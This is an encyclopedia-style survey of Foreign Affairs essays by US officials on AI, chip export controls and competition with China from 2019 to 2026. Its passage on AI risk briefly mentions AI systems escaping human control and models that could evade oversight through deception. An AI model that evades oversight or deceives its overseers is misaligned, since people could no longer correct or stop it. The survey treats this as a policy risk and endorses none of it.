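# Foreign Affairs essays by US officials on AI and American power

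## The magazine, its official authors and the policies they write about

Foreign Affairs is an American magazine about international politics. The Council on Foreign Relations, a private membership organization and think tank in New York, has published it since 1922, and many of its readers work in or near government. Since 2023, several people who made US policy on artificial intelligence have written essays in the magazine on what AI means for American power. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden from 2021 to 2025, did so first while in office and then twice in 2026 as a private citizen.

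The magazine does not endorse what its authors write. Archibald Cary Coolidge, the founding editor, wrote in the first issue that its articles would "not represent any consensus of beliefs" and that the magazine took responsibility only for giving honest, well-informed opinions a chance to appear. Foreign Affairs (2023) still printed this statement a century later, three pages ahead of an essay by Sullivan, who was then in office. The arrangement suits officials because an essay of several thousand words has room for reasoning that would not fit in a speech, and it commits the government to less than a formal strategy document does.

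George Kennan, an American diplomat who had served in Moscow, set the pattern. His article "The Sources of Soviet Conduct" appeared in July 1947 under the signature "X", because he by then headed the State Department's planning staff. Kennan argued that Soviet leaders would push outward wherever they met no resistance, and that the United States could hold them with patient, firm "containment". Strains inside the Soviet system, he thought, would in time break or soften it. Reporters identified him within weeks. Readers then took the article as the Truman administration's doctrine, and Kennan spent decades complaining that they had mistaken a mainly political argument for a military one. Sullivan's 2023 title, "The Sources of American Power", echoes Kennan's.

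### Serving and former officials

An official who publishes an essay while in office writes for the administration. Government reviewers clear the text first, checking it for secrets and for consistency with policy. Sullivan's 2023 essay uses "we" throughout and promises that "we will leave America stronger than we found it." Such an essay is good evidence of what an administration wanted allies, rivals and Congress to believe about its aims, but it reveals little about what officials disputed in private or expected to fail.

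Former officials who held security clearances must still submit their manuscripts to the government, which checks them for classified material but does not review the argument. After leaving office, Sullivan conceded in an interview with The Wire China, a news site on the Chinese economy, that "we didn't get the job done" on reducing American dependence on Chinese rare earths. A serving adviser would be unlikely to put it that way. Sullivan also criticized the Trump administration for letting Nvidia sell China a powerful chip, and defended the Biden record on China at some length.

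Former officials also have business and career interests. Kurt Campbell was running the Asia Group, a consulting firm, when *Competition Without Catastrophe* (Campbell and Sullivan, 2019) set out a China policy for the next administration. Both authors had served under President Barack Obama, and both returned to government in 2021, Campbell as the White House's Asia chief and later as deputy secretary of state. An essay by a former official can be a bid to return to government, and parts of this one read like a draft program.

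### Two essays from before the Biden administration

Campbell and Sullivan contrasted their approach with Kennan's containment, which they said rested on a prediction that the Soviet Union would collapse under its own weight. They argued that nobody could responsibly predict the same of China. In 2014, China passed 60 percent of US GDP, a level no earlier American adversary had reached. They also rejected a "grand bargain" that would concede Asia to Beijing. They wanted coexistence on favorable terms, and saw competition as a permanent condition that both governments would have to manage.

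They wanted tighter limits on technology trade and investment with China, applied "selectively rather than wholesale." The limits would cover whatever was critical to national security or human rights, and ordinary commerce would continue in the rest. Sullivan later called this approach a "small yard, high fence." They also said Washington should consult industry and other governments before restricting anything, because overreach could push third countries toward China, already the largest trading partner of most of them. They cited the first Trump administration's largely unilateral campaign against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, as a cautionary example.

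AI takes up little of the essay. It appears as a tool of Chinese surveillance, as one item in a list of things the government should fund, and as a technology that needs ethical norms.

Ben Buchanan (2020) argued in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* that policymakers worried about data and algorithms but neglected the third ingredient of AI, the computing power ("compute") that trains and runs the models. He was then a scholar at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He went on to work in the Biden White House, and Foreign Affairs later described him as having crafted that administration's AI strategy.

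The argument starts with the enormous number of calculations needed to train a model. The compute behind top AI projects grew by a factor of 300,000 between 2012 and 2018. GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model in 2020, needed the equivalent of 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a day. Only large numbers of advanced chips working in parallel can deliver that. Very few organizations could make such chips, because a factory cost upward of $20 billion and some of the machines inside cost more than $100 million each. American companies dominated chip-design software, and the leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. China imported 84 percent of its chips.

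That concentration makes chips useful to a government. People can copy an algorithm across a border in seconds, but chips have to be manufactured and shipped, so customs officers can stop them.

Buchanan did not think cutting off China's supply of chips would work forever. It might bring diminishing returns, and by removing Western competitors it could help China build its own chip industry. Limits on chipmaking machines looked more promising, since China would find those harder to copy. The Trump administration had already pressed the Netherlands in 2018 to block the sale of a single $150 million machine to China. Buchanan warned that the time to act was probably running out.

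### The measures, October 2022 to January 2025

An export control is a legal limit on selling specified goods to specified countries, usually applied through licenses. A company that wants to sell a listed item to a listed destination must apply for a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which can announce beforehand that it will normally refuse (a "presumption of denial"). US controls also cover some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington can block the sale of a chip made in Taiwan.

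These policies had precedents. As *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts, the United States and its partners ran a joint regime, CoCom, to keep advanced military technology from the Soviet bloc, and the first Trump administration restricted sales to particular Chinese firms. The Biden administration extended the restrictions from particular firms to whole classes of hardware. Drawing on reporting by Wired, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces much of the work to a few people who had overlapped at the Georgetown center and in the White House science office, and places Buchanan in that group.

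These are the main Biden-era measures that the later essays defend, criticize or build on:

- October 7, 2022: the chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced license requirements for advanced computing chips bound for China, for supercomputer parts and for chipmaking equipment. Chinese-owned factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or memory chips past set thresholds, faced a presumption of denial. Americans needed a license even to help such factories.
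- July 21, 2023: voluntary commitments. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House, among other things, to test their systems' security before release, share information about risks and invest in cybersecurity, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). No penalty attached to breaking the promise.
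- October 17, 2023: the update to the chip controls. The 2022 rule had caught only chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips, and Nvidia had designed products for China with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) dropped the test for link speed and added one for performance density. It also extended the license requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world.
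- October 30, 2023: the executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Developers of the most powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters had to report to the government, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) read as a move beyond voluntary governance. The threshold for models was 10^26 calculations in training, roughly 300 times what GPT-3 had used.
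- October 24, 2024: the national security memorandum on AI. Biden told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, more quickly, and named the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department as the companies' main contact for testing. A companion framework forbade agencies to take humans out of decisions on using nuclear weapons.
- November 16, 2024: the Biden–Xi understanding. Meeting in Lima, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no means of verifying it.
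- January 13, 2025: the AI diffusion rule, a week before Biden left office. Diffusion here means the spread of AI to other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a global licensing regime with three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. By the account in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), buyers elsewhere without special status shared a cap equivalent to 50,000 advanced chips per country, which a government could double by aligning its own controls with Washington's. China and other "countries of concern" stayed shut out. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them can run it; openly published models were exempt. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) the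 bureau gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before the time ran out.

Sullivan described the chip controls with two slogans that seem to conflict. In September 2022 he said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, and Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) records that the bureau cited those remarks when it briefed the public on the October rules. He soon added the more modest-sounding slogan of a small yard and high fence. Sullivan told The Wire China that the yard was small because it held only a few high-end technologies with national security uses, and that China could still buy chips for gaming and consumer electronics. Within the yard, the United States aimed to stay well ahead, which it could not do by selling China chips just one generation old. The restraint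 was also meant to show Beijing that Washington could escalate but was choosing not to, so that China would be careful about how it retaliated.

In a speech at the Brookings Institution in October 2024, which the White House published, Sullivan listed four questions for deciding which technologies to restrict. They were whether the technology is foundational to national security, where the United States has a distinct advantage and where it is behind, whether competitors can quickly find substitutes, and how broad a coalition Washington could build and keep around the control. Buchanan had raised the problem of substitutes in 2020, and the 2019 essay had insisted on working with allies. The record on allies is mixed. The bureau said it had consulted them before issuing its October 2022 controls, but it acted first, and Japan and the Netherlands did not introduce their own equipment controls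 until 2023.

The diffusion rule was hard to reconcile with the "small yard, high fence" slogan for a different reason. It added model weights to the controlled technologies, but the larger change was that a system built to keep chips from China and a handful of other states now set quotas for most of the world.

### Misuse, loss of control and accidental escalation

The term "AI risk" covers at least three dangers, though officials often write about it as one. A policy that reduces one of these dangers may have no effect on the others.

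Misuse is deliberate harm done with AI, such as making a weapon or attacking a network. The White House cited misuse to justify the diffusion rule, naming weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. Keeping chips and model weights away from dangerous users directly addresses misuse, at least while those users have no other supplier.

Loss of control is harm from AI systems whose behavior humans can no longer reliably direct or stop. The danger may begin inside a well-meaning American company, so restrictions on China do not address it. The relevant measures are testing, monitoring and a readiness to delay a release. The 2023 executive order recognized the problem by including models that could evade human oversight through deception in its definition of the models it covered.

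Accidental military escalation is a war, or a step toward one, that neither government intended. An AI system might cause it by misreading a radar track, or by speeding up decisions until commanders have no time to check them. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed faster military decision-making among the Chinese gains it wanted to prevent, and that speed is dangerous when both sides have it. No country can remove this risk alone, so the Lima understanding matters even though it is so limited.

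Chip controls affect the risk of losing control of AI indirectly, and analysts disagree about whether they raise or lower it. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy 2024), a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews, reports the argument that tight control helps because American firms and their regulators can still set the pace and insist on precautions while those firms hold most of the world's compute, and that this gets harder with every country that joins the race. The study also notes that the two-way race with China already gives both sides reasons to cut corners. The leader can use some of its time for safety if the controls preserve a long lead, but if they mainly convince Beijing that it must catch up no matter what, they make the race more dangerous and agreements like the one in Lima harder to reach.

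The two early essays are a baseline for the later ones. Campbell and Sullivan wrote at length about accidental escalation, but not about AI as a cause. They wanted hotlines and an equivalent of the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, and named space and cyberspace as the new places where a clash might start. They also briefly discussed misuse, in the form of Chinese surveillance. Buchanan briefly mentioned fears of an arms race, then turned to chips. None of the three writers discussed the possibility that people might lose control of AI itself.

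## 2023 to January 2025: what serving officials wrote about AI

### "The Sources of American Power"

In *The Sources of American Power*, Sullivan (2023) described the Biden administration's whole foreign policy, of which AI was a small part. The essay led the magazine's November/December issue. Sullivan wrote that a government's choices matter more than its country's land, population and resources. He argued that American governments had chosen badly in four ways since the Cold War. They had let public investment at home run down. They had neglected their alliances or, under Trump, damaged them. They had offered other countries too little help with shared problems such as disease, debt and climate change, and they had used military force without much discipline. Sullivan said the administration was correcting all four.

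Sullivan treated China as the main rival but did not expect a final victory over it. The American and Chinese economies depended on each other in a way the American and Soviet economies never had, and he expected an "ebb and flow" in which each side would make gains. He and Campbell had said much the same in 2019.

The print edition of the essay mentions AI in four passages that total about 270 of its roughly 7,000 words.

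On page 12, Sullivan lists AI with quantum computing, biotechnology, clean energy and semiconductors as fields in which the government was promoting "new breakthroughs", and adds that it was protecting America's advantages with "new export controls and investment rules, in partnership with allies." He reports that large-scale investment in chip and clean-energy production had risen 20-fold since 2019. He says nothing more here about the controls, so a newcomer would not learn that Washington was restricting chips because they are used to train AI models, which Buchanan had explained in the same magazine three years earlier.

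Sullivan next mentions military AI, which he presents as a source of strength only in his discussion of AUKUS, a defense pact between Australia, Britain and the United States (page 16). Under the pact, the three countries were to produce nuclear-powered submarines and cooperate on "advanced capabilities", including AI, autonomous platforms and electronic warfare.

The longest passage, on page 21, is about safety. Sullivan calls the need for countries to cooperate on AI "particularly urgent" and describes two non-binding steps the administration had taken. It had brought leading American companies together to make voluntary commitments, and in February 2023 it had issued a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. He wanted "strong rules and principles" to follow, but does not say what they would require. The passage is in a part of the essay about what America could offer the rest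 of the world, just after the discussion of reforming the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. Sullivan was presenting AI safety as a service to other countries and a reason for them to prefer American leadership.

On page 28 he writes that the United States and China were in a "high-stakes technological competition" but had to be able to work together on the risks of AI, because it "could pose unique challenges to humanity". He adds that this is "not a sign of going wobbly", evidently because he expects some readers in Washington to see it as one. The phrase "unique challenges to humanity" is the closest he comes to discussing loss of control, and it could equally describe a terrorist's bioweapon or an accidental war. He does not describe how an AI system might fail, what tests a model should pass before release, or any rule that would bind a company or a government.

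The idea led, thirteen months later, to the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, described it as the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on the national security risks of AI.

The "small yard" slogan first appears in these essays on page 27, where Sullivan attributes it to "some", though he had done more than anyone to spread it. He writes that the administration wanted to "de-risk" its trade with China without cutting it off, by putting focused restrictions on "a targeted number of sensitive technologies." He names neither AI nor chips. He answers critics who called the restrictions protectionist with "This is untrue", arguing that they were narrow and that America had imposed them together with partners. The claim about partners is generous, since Washington moved first and its partners followed later.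 Readers also could not judge whether the restrictions were narrow, because the essay does not list the restricted technologies.

When the national security adviser's essay went to press on October 2, 2023, the administration was already finishing measures far more specific than anything in it. The wider chip controls and the executive order on AI both came out later that month.

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, Sullivan revised the essay for online publication. The journalist Jeet Heer (2023), in *Jake Sullivan’s Rewrite Can’t Paper Over an Impoverished Foreign Policy*, pointed out that Sullivan had cut a line calling the Middle East "quieter than it has been for decades." The four AI passages and the "small yard" passage are identical in both versions. The revised text mentions Biden's trip to Israel on October 18, a day after the new chip controls, but not the controls themselves.

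### Former officials that autumn: Flournoy, Kissinger and Allison

Michèle Flournoy ran policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2012. Her essay "AI Is Already at War", in the same issue of Foreign Affairs, is entirely about AI, so it covers much that Sullivan left out. By 2023 she was managing partner of the consulting firm WestExec Advisors, and she disclosed in the essay that she had advised two of the companies whose products she used as examples.

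Her main demand was that the United States move quickly. Some researchers had called for a pause in AI development, which she thought impossible because the mathematics was public, the skills had spread and there was too much money to be made. She also thought a pause would be a mistake because China was working hard to overtake the United States. She argued that the first military to build AI into its operations would make faster and better-informed decisions. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would arrive from far away and in smaller numbers, and swarms of cheap drones could make up some of the difference.

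Most of the obstacles she saw were administrative. The Pentagon had too few people who could test AI tools. It spent years writing specifications for software, as it did for submarines, and could not easily move money from a failing project to a promising one. Many foreign engineers trained at American universities had to go home because of visa rules.

Flournoy described several ways military AI could go wrong. A model might mistake a civilian for a target. Commanders might trust a system whose reasoning nobody could follow, or use it in a situation very different from the one its developers had in mind. An enemy might feed false data to an image-recognition system so that it picked out a civilian vehicle instead of a military one. Pentagon rules already called for rigorous testing, a defined use for each system and a way to switch it off if it behaved unexpectedly. She also wanted to make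 vendors disclose where their training data came from, and to have every model's behavior "fully understood" by the people who built and used it.

That last condition, explainability, is hard to reconcile with her demand for speed. Nobody in 2023 could fully explain why a large language model gave a particular answer. A Pentagon that enforced the condition would have had to give up some of the tools she recommended, including a language model that would use Xi's speeches and US intelligence reports to predict what he might do about Taiwan. She asked for explainability "without stifling innovation" but did not say which should take priority.

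Flournoy's account of nuclear weapons has a similar gap. She wrote that the Pentagon had forbidden AI in nuclear command and control, but the framework that Biden approved in 2024 covered only the decision to use the weapons. Yet she also describes US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, using AI to help warn officials about the movement of nuclear-armed missiles, and a president might act on that information in a crisis.

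She mentions a May 2023 letter in which the heads of almost every major American AI lab warned that their inventions might threaten humanity's existence. She then returns to weapons, and her later phrase "rogue systems" refers to ones that kill American troops or civilians in or near a combat zone. She does want Washington to discuss AI with China, as it discussed nuclear arms with the Soviet Union. She also wants countries that agree on norms to threaten violators with sanctions, criminal charges and, in extreme cases, military action.

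Henry Kissinger was secretary of state in the 1970s, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, had served in the Pentagon under President Bill Clinton. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) argued that the risk of catastrophe from unconstrained AI was serious enough that governments had to act before they fully understood it.

Kissinger and Allison took their method from nuclear history. In 1946 the United States proposed handing its atomic weapons to a UN authority that would be the only body allowed to have them, and the Soviet Union refused. They concluded that no great power gives up a technology it fears a rival will use against it. For that reason they dismissed three proposals from 2023: Elon Musk's six-month pause, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's plan for a global governing body. The Cold War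 agreements that worked were narrower. Both superpowers wanted to avoid accidents and keep other countries from getting the bomb, so they could agree on particular limits while competing over everything else. In 2023 only the United States and China could train the most advanced models, so the two governments might still be able to agree on limits.

They also listed ways AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development and, they argued, will give too little weight to the national interest. Inspectors can count warheads, but AI is digital and its use is hard to observe. Nuclear arms control took decades, but they thought restraints on AI had to come before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts expected within five years. Sullivan wrote nothing as direct about loss of control.

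They proposed that Biden and Xi talk privately around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain what risks he saw and how he was stopping his country's companies from exporting them, and scientists from both countries would advise the two leaders. In the United States, a national commission would draw up mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of the compute needed to train large models and stress tests for extreme risks before release. In the longer run, they wanted an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

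Kissinger and Allison's argument is weakest on verification. Nuclear inspectors visit physical sites and measure physical material, but Kissinger and Allison call the essence of AI "conceptual" and do not say what AI inspectors would count. The obvious candidate is compute, since large clusters of chips are also physical. They wanted the American commission to track compute, but they never suggest that inspectors could count it.

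Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their officials would discuss AI. Kissinger died two weeks later. Allison (2024) returned to the subject the following autumn and wrote that no one knew how likely the risks were or what to do about them.

### Burns, Blinken and Neuberger

Three more serving officials discussed AI in the magazine before Biden left office, each from the point of view of a different job.

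In *Spycraft and Statecraft*, CIA director William Burns (2024) called the current revolution in technology, which includes AI, more sweeping than the Industrial Revolution, but he described a modest role for AI. "AI won't replace human analysts," he wrote, "but it is already empowering them." The CIA was building tools to digest the mass of public and secret material that reached its analysts, so that they could spend their time on judgment.

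Burns warned that rivals' street cameras with facial recognition, and their software for finding patterns in large amounts of data, made it much harder for American officers to meet sources unseen. The CIA had appointed its first chief technology officer and set up a center for working with private companies, partly to use the same techniques against its opponents. Flournoy had warned that a language model used for intelligence work might "hallucinate", or draw inferences from nothing. Burns does not raise that problem, although an analyst who reads a summary instead of the documents would have difficulty noticing it.

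Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, argued in *America's Strategy of Renewal* (2024) that the United States could not work on AI with democracies alone. It needed "multiple coalitions that include nondemocracies", provided they were willing to help with shared problems. He reported that the G-7 group of rich democracies had developed governance frameworks for AI, that more than 120 countries, including China, had joined in crafting the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and that more than 50 had signed the American framework on military AI. That framework had begun as the declaration that Sullivan mentioned in 2023.

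These were real diplomatic gains, and Sullivan had much less to report a year earlier. But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and neither is the military framework. Blinken does not say what the signatories would have to do differently, and he describes the problem only as "evolving opportunities and risks".

He discusses chips separately, in a passage on technology and alliances that does not mention AI. He writes that Japan and the Netherlands had joined in keeping the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China "at our urging". This is franker than Sullivan's "in partnership with others" because it makes clear that Washington pressed the two countries to act.

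Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, wrote *Spy vs. AI* for Foreign Affairs in January 2025, in her last weeks in the post. She opened with the U-2, the spy plane the United States developed in the 1950s, when its German wartime photographs of the Soviet Union were out of date. She saw a similar opportunity in large language models, which could get intelligence to decision-makers faster. She also saw a risk that adversaries would use the same technology to uncover American operations.

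Neuberger wanted the United States to be first to benefit from AI, first to protect itself against hostile uses of it, and first to use it "in line with the laws and values of a democracy." The first two goals are about getting ahead of rivals, but the third limits what American agencies may do and can slow them down, because checking a model before using it takes time. Flournoy had called this a conundrum. Neuberger's opening obscures the conflict by presenting the third goal as another race for America to win.

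### Low priority, or the wrong place to discuss it?

Serving officials may have written so little about safety because they did not consider it a very high priority, or because an essay by someone in office is a poor place to discuss it, and there is evidence for both explanations.

Sullivan, Burns and Blinken each had to cover an entire government's or agency's work in a single article while wars were under way. Officials write such articles largely to defend a record, so they have little reason to raise a problem that nobody knows how to solve. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Foreign Policy Legacy* treats Blinken's article as one of the "victory laps" that administrations take near the end of a term. Blinken writes in the article, "I don't do politics; I do policy", but he repeatedly credits "President Biden and Vice President Harris" with the administration's successes, five weeks before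 an election in which Harris was the Democratic candidate.

Sullivan's office also limited what he could write, since he could hardly announce export rules or an executive order that the government had not yet issued. In *Jake Sullivan can't save the world*, the writer Robert Kaplan recalls that Kennan's ambassador in Moscow encouraged him to write exactly what he thought, no matter whom it offended in Washington. Kaplan connects this with the "X" article, though it better fits the secret telegram that Kennan sent from Moscow in 1946. Either way, Sullivan lacked that freedom because he was signing as national security adviser.

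Sullivan could still have included a paragraph on how AI might escape human control. The idea was already public. The labs' leaders had warned publicly about AI five months earlier, and the executive order, which came out within a week of the online essay, also allowed for the possibility. Sullivan had room for it too, since he devotes several sentences to Beijing's view that guardrails between rivals encourage recklessness, as seat belts supposedly do in drivers, and answers that seat belts halve traffic deaths.

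Sullivan, Burns and Blinken all explain what the United States stands to lose if a rival gets ahead in AI. None of them considers that the country might also lose power by losing control of AI that American companies had built. The executive order is strong evidence that the administration cared about safety. These officials probably saw safety as work for regulators and diplomats, and American power as a question of who led in the technology.

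## 2025 to January 2026: former officials on the race with China

### The Trump administration and "AI dominance"

Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and the Biden officials who had designed the chip controls became outside critics. Trump immediately rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Three days later he signed his own, which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*. On July 23 the White House published an action plan titled "Winning the Race". Its commitments include lighter regulation, faster construction of data centers and American leadership in AI diplomacy, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states.

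The Trump administration first loosened the rules for buyers outside China. In a May 8 post recorded by the think tank CNAS (2025), Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote, "To win the AI race, the Biden AI diffusion rule must go." The government rescinded the rule that month, arguing that it was too burdensome and that its country tiers would alienate partners. Sacks also cited the race to justify selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

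In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to fit within Biden's limits, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It reversed that decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology. In December, after a summit with Xi, Trump said he would also let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the government began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months. Nvidia halted the approved shipments in November 2026 without saying why.

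Republican former officials had called for a harder line on China in Foreign Affairs in 2024. Robert O'Brien, the last national security adviser of Trump's first term, wrote in "The Return of Peace Through Strength" that the United States should separate its economy from China's and tighten export controls on any technology China could use. Matt Pottinger, who had been O'Brien's deputy, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who led the House committee on China, argued in "No Substitute for Victory" that Biden should have been trying to win the competition with China rather than manage it. They hoped it would end with a China free of communist rule. Neither essay was mainly about AI, but all three men took a stricter position on China than the policy Trump later adopted. In *America Cannot Surrender Its AI Dominance*, a January 2025 article for another magazine, O'Brien called the diffusion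 rule a gift to China because it would stop American companies from selling freely to allies while Huawei looked for customers. His argument supported selling chips to allies but not to China. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Trump Must Protect American AI From China* made the same distinction in June 2025 and called for a new framework to replace the rule.

### Colin Kahl, from "winning" to "myth"

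Colin Kahl held Flournoy's former job running policy at the Pentagon from 2021 to 2023, then returned to Stanford University. In January 2025, as Biden was leaving office, he published *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, the first of three essays on the AI race. The subtitle was a call for Trump to build on Biden's work. Kahl wrote that a growing number of experts expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He compared AGI to millions of brilliant minds working at machine speed, and said the United States had "no time to spare" in forming a global strategy.

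The essay was soon out of date. Within days of its publication, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that made many people doubt the American lead. CFR's *DeepSeek Upends AI Competition, With Adam Segal* discusses the release. By May, Trump had scrapped the most ambitious part of Biden's chip policy.

In July, Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organization that often works for the Pentagon, published *The Real AI Race*. They argued that the United States was in at least five races with China and had an edge in only one, so the government was wrong to think of a single sprint to AGI. Kahl and Mitre summarized the argument in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, and Kahl expanded on it that November in a Carnegie podcast with Christopher Chivvis, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025).

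The United States was ahead in the race to innovate, meaning the race for AGI. Kahl told Chivvis that the best Chinese models were about six months behind, though a year or two earlier he would have said one to two years. The gap in compute was much wider, with about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI compute in the United States or run by American companies and about 15 percent belonging to China. Kahl and Mitre wanted Washington to protect this lead with strict export controls and better security at AI labs, and to help the labs get power, data and talent.

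The United States and China were also racing to use AI in their armed forces and intelligence agencies. Kahl and Mitre complained that the US agencies bought technology slowly and had no early access to the newest models, while Beijing could order Chinese companies to work with its military. Kahl expected AI to speed up every step of combat, from spotting a target to striking it. He had seen in Ukraine how jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Software on the drone can then steer it to the target. The Pentagon directive that his office drafted requires human judgment over the use of force, and he thought such a drone could meet that standard if commanders had good reason to trust it.

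China was strongest in the race to bring AI into the economy, at least in manufacturing. By Kahl's figures, China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States installed about 35,000. China's population is aging, so its government has less to fear from machines that replace workers. Kahl and Mitre recommended tax credits and grants for AI in American industry, and large retraining programs for workers who lost their jobs.

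Washington and Beijing were also competing to supply the "tech stack" (the chips, data centers, models and standards) on which other countries would run AI. Sacks had said that America would win if 80 percent of the world used its stack. Kahl and Mitre shared the goal but doubted that the market would achieve it, because American companies invest where customers are rich or numerous. China was offering poorer countries "good enough" systems with subsidized infrastructure, so Kahl and Mitre wanted the US government to help finance American alternatives. Kahl also worried about censorship, since a student who asked a Chinese model about the South China Sea might never learn that an international tribunal had rejected China's claims there in 2016.

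The last was a race to the bottom, in which companies and governments in a hurry are tempted to cut corners on safety. Kahl and Mitre wanted both countries to avoid it and named three possible results: misuse by rogue states or terrorists, accidental military escalation, and "a loss of control over a superintelligent system." None of the serving officials who wrote for the magazine between 2023 and January 2025 had been so direct. Kahl and Mitre reported that experts at leading labs expected their models to become capable during 2025 of helping people design pathogens or launch devastating cyberattacks.

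Their remedies were modest by comparison, and none would require a company to delay a dangerous model. They wanted the government to evaluate frontier models for misuse, rehearse its response to an AI disaster, and start exchanging information with China about incidents and safety practices.

Kahl's third essay, *The Myth of the AI Race*, came out on January 12, 2026. He argued that AI competition had no single finish line, and that the most likely result was "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States and China would each lead in different parts of the field. American firms would sell the most advanced services, while Chinese firms would spread cheaper models around the world and build AI into factories and machines.

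His view of the technical balance had changed less than the titles suggest. He still thought the United States had a clear advantage at the frontier, and he estimated that its companies controlled roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute, compared with China's 10 percent. But he now thought the best American and Chinese models differed only marginally for many everyday uses, such as translation and routine code. He also thought Trump's H200 decision had made a divided outcome more likely because it would ease China's worst shortage.

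His view of what the United States could achieve changed more. In July he and Mitre were still advising Washington on how to win, but by January he was telling it to adapt to a long competition without a clear winner and to work with China on shared dangers. In 2019, Campbell and Sullivan had taken much the same view of the whole relationship with China. Arbel and Tokson (2026) went further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that the race was not worth running at all.

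### "The AI Grand Bargain"

In 2020, Buchanan explained in Foreign Affairs how chips gave Washington power over China. In the November/December 2025 issue, he and Tantum Collins, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, wrote about what the United States itself lacked. Buchanan and Collins (2025) argued in *The AI Grand Bargain* that American companies had gone about as far as they could with little help from the state. Private investors had funded AI on a scale that once only governments could afford, because AI, unlike nuclear weapons or space flight, had attracted paying customers early. But money alone could not get companies power lines, visas for their researchers or protection from foreign spies.

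Electricity was the most urgent need. Buchanan and Collins cited an estimate by Anthropic, the AI company, that the United States would need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. The country had added almost no net capacity between 2005 and 2020. It added more than 100 gigawatts after Biden took office, but they said Trump's budget law and other measures had since "gutted" key parts of that effort. China produced more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in some months it installed over 90 gigawatts of new clean capacity. Buchanan and Collins wanted companies to pay for new plants and the government to remove the permit rules and grid delays that slowed them.

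They warned that if that failed, American companies would train their most advanced models in places like the Gulf, where a host government could punish Washington "with the flick of a switch." The diffusion rule had dealt with this danger. The Carnegie Endowment explains that the rule let American data center companies exceed the caps on chips abroad only if they kept most of their advanced chips at home.

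Buchanan and Collins cited a Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021, which found that 70 percent of top US-based AI researchers were foreign-born. Before Trump's second term, 70 percent of students in American graduate programs in AI also came from other countries, and most such students had historically stayed in the United States. The administration was now discouraging them, most visibly with a $100,000 fee on applications for the main skilled-worker visa. Buchanan and Collins warned that some would go to China instead.

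They also wanted the government to help AI companies defend themselves against Chinese espionage. A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. Techniques for getting more out of each chip are especially valuable to China, which is short of chips. The authors thought companies guarded these techniques far less well than the government had guarded its atomic secrets. American agencies could warn labs about hacking attempts, advise on security and help vet foreign recruits. Vetting could slow the hiring of the foreign researchers the authors wanted to attract, and they did not say how strict it should be.

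In return, companies would help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use frontier AI. Buchanan and Collins recalled that Britain and France invented the tank but Germany mastered it first. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had laid out how such cooperation might work and banned some uses, including domestic surveillance. Trump had not repealed it, but Buchanan and Collins saw little progress in carrying it out, and many of the government's AI experts had left or lost their jobs.

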